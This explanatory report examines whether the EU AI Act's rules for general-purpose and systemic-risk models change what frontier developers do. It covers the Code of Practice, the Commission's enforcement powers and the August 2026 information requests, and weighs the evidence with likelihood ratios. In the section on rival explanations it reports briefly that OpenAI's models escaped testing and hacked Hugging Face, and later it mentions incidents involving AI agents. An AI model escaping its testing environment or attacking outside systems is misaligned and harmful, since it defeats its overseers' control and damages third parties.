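# Evidence from 2026 and 2027 on whether EU AI rules bind frontier developers

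## The EU rules for the most capable AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and the duties grow with the risk of the use. A separate part, Chapter V, concerns the models inside those products. It places duties on every company that builds a general-purpose AI model and sells it or gives it away in the EU, and further duties on the few companies whose models are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known of these developers. (The legal term is "provider".)

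The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is solely responsible for enforcing Chapter V, which it does through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. In December 2026 it was still unclear whether these powers change what developers do. Much of the answer depends on which models the rules cover, what the rules require of their developers, and what the Commission can do to a developer that doesn't comply.

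### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Developers cannot easily check their own models against this definition, so the Commission added a numerical test in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications) and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one figure that a developer can estimate. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable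 numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

A model can meet the test and still not be general-purpose if it does only one narrow job, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that reads the Act differently risks enforcement action.

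The duties apply to whoever first supplies a model for use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free, wherever the developer is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying a model there. The European Commission, in its published answers to common questions, also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service that the company offers to others in the EU. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on duties of its own only if the change is significant, which usually means that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

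The Commission also defines a single model broadly. It counts everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities) as the same model, even if the company later markets an improved version under a new name. The Commission chose this reading for legal certainty, since nobody has found a good way to separate a small update from a new model. A launch that the press reports as a new model may therefore be, in law, a later version of an old one.

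### The systemic-risk class

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

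*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. A model enters automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. Otherwise, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it used less compute. It decides using criteria in an annex to the Act, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

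Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute than the threshold, those models would come under these rules only if officials decided to designate them, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

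*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan and reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins, so it can receive a notification well before the model is finished. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25) and explain how the developer calculated it.

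A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because in its view a model with good safeguards still presents risks that need continued assessment. A developer that fails to notify faces designation and a possible fine. If the Commission designates a model under the annex criteria, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must then give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

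### What developers owe

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. It contains four duties:

- to write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request;
- to give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
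- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

Article 55 adds four more duties for systemic-risk models, and most disputes about frontier developers concern these duties. According to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission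 reads the duty to assess and mitigate risks as continuous, starting with the large pre-training run and lasting as long as the model is in use.

Article 55 sets no capability limit and no fixed level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. Its key terms are "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art", so two developers could do very different amounts of work and both maintain that they comply. Most of the documents needed to settle such a dispute are confidential, because the Act protects whatever developers hand over, including trade secrets.

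### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is an attempt to turn these general duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other interested groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states then confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models.

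The safety chapter consists of numbered commitments, each divided into measures. Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk, and a Model Report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. Commitment 6 covers cybersecurity and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk within the company, illustrates the level of detail. A signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

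Even with this much detail, the commitment's meaning can still be disputed. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment alone, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The analysis concentrates on the measure that assigns the four responsibilities "because the need for clarification is greatest here", and ends with a checklist for companies.

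By September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

A developer that does not sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55 it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The developer has to explain what it does instead and why that is good enough. The Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists such reports among the documents that developers file through a secure EU platform. According to the Commission, signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signing does not give a developer immunity or a formal presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that presumption for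 companies that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has requested for this purpose. The Code is a way to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard is available.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office's mildest step is to talk with developers. In what staff call technical compliance dialogues, they review a company's methods and ask for improvements. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it takes any of the next three steps.

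The next step is an information request under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition. The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may leave the reply to its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

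If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requiring that the answers be insufficient. Independent experts can do the testing. The Commission can ask for access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to reach a model, or by deeper technical means, including source code.

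The Commission can then require the developer to act. *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition allows it to request measures that bring a developer into line with the basic duties of Article 53. It also allows requests for measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Before the Commission can use that provision to demand better safeguards from a frontier developer, someone must therefore have tested the model on its behalf, which takes access, expertise and time. The most severe measure is restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. A developer can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may make those commitments legally binding before closing the matter.

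The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with any of the formal steps. *Article 101*, in the Commission's edition, caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the developer intentionally or negligently breached the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a required measure. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for ignoring a request even if its models comply with the Act.

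Before fining a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, under procedural rules the Commission has to adopt separately. It must also take account of commitments the developer made under the Code. The Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The timetable and the AI Office's approach

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market on or after that date. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce them. It promised to focus on technical exchanges with developers and to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date,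 as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor.

*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission has a broad idea of what counts as one model, and it acknowledges that the 2027 deadline also applies to a version launched in late 2026 if that version descends from a pre-training run whose first product went on sale before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell which launches qualify for the later deadline, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training. If the Commission takes no action over a particular model, the reason may be that the model's deadline has not passed.

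In an answer on its website, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August [2026]", except that the dialogues might intensify. It may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers found it difficult to predict how often that would be, and noted that other European bodies, among them the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, had called for strong enforcement. Relying on dialogue makes the AI Office's ordinary work hard to observe from outside, because a developer that improves its testing after a private conversation leaves much the same public record as one that was never asked to improve it.

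The AI Office gets some information from people other than the developers. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead to an evaluation or a designation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The public can submit complaints through an online tool, but only about AI systems the AI Office supervises, not about the models themselves. People who work with developers can report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate channel for reporting its developer.

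The AI Office moved beyond dialogue on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, when it sent developers its first formal information requests, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

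## What it means for a rule to bind and how to weigh the signs

The August requests show that the Commission has begun to use its powers. Whether those powers matter depends on what the companies then do. A rule binds a developer when the developer acts differently than it would have without the rule and gives something up by doing so. It may spend money or staff time, launch later, release a weaker product, or disclose something it would have preferred to keep private.

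Suppose a company plans to spend four weeks testing whether a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but its lawyers conclude that the AI Act requires eight. If the company then tests for eight weeks and launches a month late, the Act has bound it. The Act would not have bound the company if it had planned eight weeks from the start, although an inspector would find the same test results in both cases.

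Rules can bind to different degrees, and a developer may find one duty burdensome and another trivial. Asking whether the rules make a substantial difference to how frontier developers test, secure or release their models is more useful than asking whether they impose any burden, since nearly every developer spends something on the Commission's paperwork. A rule can also bind a developer whose conduct stays the same, if competition would otherwise have led it to cut its testing.

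### Compliance, enforcement and effectiveness

Compliance means that conduct matches the rule, whatever the reason. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes it from effectiveness, which is the degree to which a rule changes behaviour as intended. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, the catch quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect and the quotas made little difference to the hunt. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories polluted less.

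A rule can also bind a company that doesn't fully comply with it. If a rule requires eight weeks of testing and a company responds by going from four weeks to six, it has broken the rule but still changed its conduct because of it. A rule that binds may also be ineffective. If a developer holds a model back from Europe to avoid the paperwork and doesn't change the model, it has lost sales because of the rules, but the model is no safer.

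Enforcement is what the regulator does, such as demanding documents, opening a case or imposing a fine. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, or change its plans because it expects a case that never comes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, did change companies' behaviour. In Christoph's account, platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality "recalibrated" once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. Christoph gives no example of a practice that a platform changed, so this is more a plausible explanation of how enforcement could change behaviour than evidence that it did.

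### Why high compliance may mean little

In the early 1990s some scholars noticed that states generally keep their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They concluded that regulators should treat most failures as problems to solve through discussion, technical help and openness. Critics call this group the managerial school. The AI Office takes a similar approach in preferring dialogue to formal powers.

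The best-known criticism is in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same low number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break.

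Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a celebrated agreement with little depth, because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff and agree to lower it. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

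Oil tanker regulation shows what a binding rule looks like. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 governments began to require special ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Owners had good reason to avoid the tanks, which were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, but almost all of them installed them. A day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

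The same suspicion applies to the AI Act. Companies helped shape the Code, and the Act's loose key terms may require nothing new of them. If every developer complies in 2027 and nobody pays a fine, the rules may be working well or may require very little. The tanker case also suggests that the Commission's power to restrict a model's availability could matter more than its power to fine, at least for a developer that makes more than 3% of its turnover in Europe.

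### The case for taking compliance seriously

Other scholars accept that states choose their treaties but deny that this makes compliance uninformative. They came to debate the question statistically, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict current-account payments, such as payments for imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the governments that signed may already have been inclined to comply. After allowing for this, she estimated a reduction of about 13 points.

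Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that intend to comply and then give them a reputation to lose when they are tempted to break their promise. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. Both sides found some effect, so they disagree mainly about its size.

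This reply fits the Code of Practice fairly well. The developers that signed may be those that found it easy to sign, but a public promise can still restrain them later, for example when a rival is about to launch a better model. The Act, by contrast, applies whether or not a developer has signed anything. Selection is therefore a bigger problem when comparing signatories with non-signatories than when studying the Act as a whole, though it remains a problem there because lawmakers can also choose undemanding rules.

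Simmons and Hopkins also count early compliance as a possible effect of a treaty, because governments may change their policies to prepare for signing. A developer that expanded its testing in 2025 because it expected enforcement in August 2026 would be a similar case. A comparison of conduct just before and just after 2 August 2026 would not show that change.

The choice of baseline can also exaggerate a rule's effect. As *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains, the Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when a treaty was signed or the trend before it. The trend is the better choice for AI because models are becoming more capable so quickly that developers would probably do more safety testing each year under any law. Measuring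 from a fixed starting point would credit the AI Act with all of that growth.

### Other explanations for a safety measure

A developer that announces a new safeguard in 2026 could have many reasons for it. The company's own policy may require it, perhaps because its engineers think the model is dangerous without it. Customers may ask for it, as when a bank wants to see test results before building a product on a model. The developer may also want to protect its reputation, especially after an accident. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen a safety law that it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company under that kind of public pressure might well improve its safeguards even without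 EU rules.

American law is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it covers many of the same companies and imposes similar requirements. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Baker Botts's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, describes a law that lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. This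 design makes company policy and legal duty hard to tell apart.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act can explain what a developer did in 2026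 only if the developer was preparing for it, but in 2027 it becomes a much stronger rival to the EU rules as an explanation.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026, and it starts to apply in 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an audit by an independent third party, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer that hires outside auditors in 2027 may therefore be responding to the Illinois law.

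A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had also used export controls against models. So pre-launch testing by US officials, and any resulting delay or safeguard, can have nothing to do with the EU.

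These laws only partly overlap with the AI Act, and the gaps are useful. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) puts the California threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and New York uses the same figure. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding class starting at 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore normally falls in that class but outside the two states' definition of a frontier model.

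American and EU rules also differ in the harms they cover. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the state's law concerns risks of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Commission's list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. American law is therefore a less likely explanation when a developer starts testing for manipulation than when it tests for help with biological weapons. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), so it is a weak explanation for whatever OpenAI did in response.

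Even a clear difference between EU and American law does not show whether the EU rules bind a developer, because companies prefer to run one procedure everywhere. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their users are. Developers could then apply EU rules in America, or American rules to models that only EU law covers.

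Overlapping laws create a problem for the definition of binding. Suppose SB 53 and the AI Act each require a published safety framework, and either law alone would be enough to make a company publish one. Repealing one law would then change nothing, so by the definition neither law binds, although together they do. The EU rules add nothing in that case, but they might start to bind if the American laws were repealed or overridden. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that federal policy may challenge or override some state laws.

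### The likelihood ratio

Many causes can produce the same safety measure, so few observations prove that the EU rules bind, but an observation can still make it more or less probable that they do. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the rules bind divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the rules bind, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that they don't. A ratio close to 1 is weak evidence either way.

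A published safety framework is weak evidence that the EU rules bind, because California also requires large developers to publish one. Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer would publish one with probability 0.95 if the EU rules bind and 0.90 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who began at 50% should move to about 51%. Rival explanations weaken a sign by making it likely even if the EU rules have no effect.

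A fine or a legally binding commitment would be stronger evidence. The following numbers are also illustrative. A reader starts at 50% and thinks that the Commission will impose a fine or accept a binding commitment from a frontier developer by the end of 2027 with probability 0.4 if the rules bind, and 0.1 if they do not. The calculation is easiest with 200 imaginary cases, 100 in which the rules bind and 100 in which they do not:

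| By the end of 2027 | Rules bind | Rules do not bind | Share in which the rules bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or binding commitment | 40 | 10 | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Neither | 60 | 90 | 60 of 150, or 40% |

Odds give the same result. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Seeing a fine or commitment has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Seeing neither has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or two-thirds, so the odds become 2 to 3, or 40%.

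The conclusion also depends on the initial estimate. A sceptic who began with a 20% probability that the rules bind would raise it to 50% after a fine or commitment and lower it to about 14% without one.

The absence of a fine moves the estimate less than a fine does, because the reader thinks a fine or commitment is less likely than not even if the rules bind. Experience with the Digital Services Act supports some patience. The largest platforms' duties began to apply in August 2023 and the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The absence of a fine by December 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence than its absence by December 2027 would be. For a reader who put the chance of a fine or commitment by December 2026 at 5% if the rules bind and 1% if they do not, seeing neither would lower the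 estimate only from 50% to 49%.

A serious objection to the figure of 0.4 is that strong rules could produce few fines, because the Commission will find little to punish if developers fear it enough to obey. A reader who finds this persuasive might use 0.2 instead. A fine or commitment would then raise the estimate only to 67%, and the absence of both would lower it only to 47%. It also matters which of the two occurs, because a fine penalises past conduct and may change nothing afterwards, while a binding commitment obliges the developer to do particular things. But a commitment to continue what the company already does would not change its behaviour.

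### Why silence is ambiguous

Most of the time there will be no public sign, which is consistent with at least three situations. Developers may be complying quietly, perhaps making expensive changes they have no reason to advertise. The AI Office may be pressing them in confidential dialogues. Or the Office may be doing so little that developers can safely ignore it. The rules may well bind in the first two situations but probably do not in the third.

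Inaction is a real possibility. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But a small staff could also explain a preference for dialogue, which needs fewer people than a formal case.

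American sources will not always supply the missing information. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a developer could report the same event to both New York and the EU without the public learning of either report. Silence is more informative after an event that should have produced a visible response. If a serious accident becomes public and a year later neither the developer nor the Commission has announced any change, quiet compliance becomes a much less convincing explanation.

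### Signs with a common cause

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each new ratio is conditional on the evidence already counted. This matters for formal proceedings and fines because a fine is a later step in the same dispute. Suppose, again for illustration, that the Commission opens proceedings with probability 0.6 if the rules bind and 0.3 if they do not, and that every fine or commitment comes out of such proceedings. Opening a case then has a ratio of 2 and raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. Once a case is open, the chance of a fine or commitment is two-thirds if the rules bind and one-third if they do not, so either outcome has a further ratio of 2 and raises the estimate to 80%, as in the earlier example. Multiplying by the full 4 from that example would count the opening of the case twice and give 89%. If the Commission instead closes the case with neither a fine nor a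 commitment, the estimate returns to 50%.

Signs can also be linked because one event caused them all. After an incident like the Hugging Face hack, a developer might add safeguards, write to lawmakers and answer questions from several regulators within a few weeks. Counting each of these as separate evidence about the AI Act would overstate the case, since embarrassment alone might have caused them all. Similarly, ten newspaper reports of one Commission announcement count as one sign.

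## The first information requests and the developers outside the Code

The AI Office's letter of 24 August 2026 was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm acts as an EU representative for model developers, found it less simple than the title suggested. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission has not published the letters or named the recipients. Most of what outsiders know comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and the spokesman Thomas Regnier.

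### What the AI Office asked

Virkkunen described two sets of questions in an interview on 26 August, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set, on security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. It covered how these companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The set also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

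The Act covers some of these subjects more directly than others. Article 55 explicitly covers the security of the physical infrastructure, so a developer can hardly dispute that question. The article doesn't require outsiders to test a model, although the Code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. A developer that hasn't signed could reply that its own staff test the model, and the Commission would then have to argue that internal testing alone falls short of the state of the art.

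Signatories had some warning about the question on monitoring. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the AI Office discussed the subject with them on 17 July and explained how analysing the way people use a model can form part of post-release monitoring under the Code. A signatory that expanded its monitoring over the summer may have been responding to that meeting rather than to the formal request five weeks later.

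The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The summary follows a Commission template and gives an overview of the data and lists the main collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official complained in March that larger developers hesitated to share information, including the summary, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

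Published accounts differ on when the letters went out. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September, but that is the day the Commission publicly confirmed the requests. Virkkunen had already said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, which fits Mätzler's date.

The number of recipients is less clear. Virkkunen said "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions, but the Commission's spokesman used the same figure for the whole exercise. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported him saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*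 (2026). These statements are consistent if nearly all recipients got the copyright questions and a smaller group of them also got the security questions. Mätzler's description of the letters also suggests this. The Commission has not said how large the smaller group is.

It is also unclear whether the best-known developers were in that group. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the questions to every developer because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. A developer that got no letter in August may therefore have already answered the same questions in private. The Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether either company was among the recipients, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news item based partly on the Italian agency ANSA. By October both had received requests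 about incidents involving their AI agents, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, and further questions followed in November.

### How an Article 91 request works

The Commission sent the letters under Article 91 of the Act. It can request information on its own initiative or when prompted by the Scientific Panel or a national market surveillance authority. These authorities police AI products in their member states and may need information about the model inside a product. Each letter must specify the information the Commission wants. The Commission can evaluate the model if the answer is insufficient, and can fine the developer if the answer is missing or misleading.

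The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can ignore a "simple request" for information without penalty, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission can then adopt a formal decision that requires a reply, and fine the company if it still doesn't answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a new request if a developer doesn't answer, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

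Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, whatever the letter's title. A developer that ignores a first request may therefore already be liable, even if the Commission would in practice write again before fining it.

Sources also differ on the maximum fine for failing to answer a request. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the general 3% cap. The Institute is right, because Article 101 contains only one cap. Christoph's figures match Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum fine of €20 million under Christoph's reading and €60 million under the Institute's.

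Written answers matter more under the AI Act than under some other EU laws. Orrick (2024) pointed out, when the Act was nearing adoption, that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act let the Commission interview people and inspect premises, whereas the AI Act gives it no direct power to do either when supervising model developers. If a developer writes that only twelve employees can access its model's weights, the Commission can ask for access logs or a description of the controls, but it cannot inspect the office. Testing the model would not verify the claim either, because a model's behaviour reveals little about who can copy it. The risk of a fine for a false answer is therefore the main reason to trust what developers write about security.

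### Developers outside the Code

The European Commission notes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and it has promised them "increased trust". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that other developers compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that these developers may receive more information requests because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

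Meta, the largest company in this position, publicly refused to sign, as TechBriefly reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta could object to the Code and still comply fully with the law. It also has strong reasons to answer carefully, because it earns a large part of its income in Europe and a fine of 3% of its 2025 turnover of about $200 billion would be roughly $6 billion.

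xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and objected in particular to the Code's copyright provisions. The AI Office can therefore check xAI's safety work against the Code, but xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. This makes xAI a useful case. The same management runs the same models under a public promise on safety and without one on copyright. If xAI later publishes a detailed training-data summary, its promise under the Code can't be the explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because xAI presumably signed the chapter that would change its plans least.

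The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed either. All three have released models whose weights anyone can download, which reduces their duties. The open-source exemption also frees a developer from appointing an EU representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. The developer must still publish a training-data summary. A company that keeps a model's weights to itself and sells access in the EU must meet all the duties.

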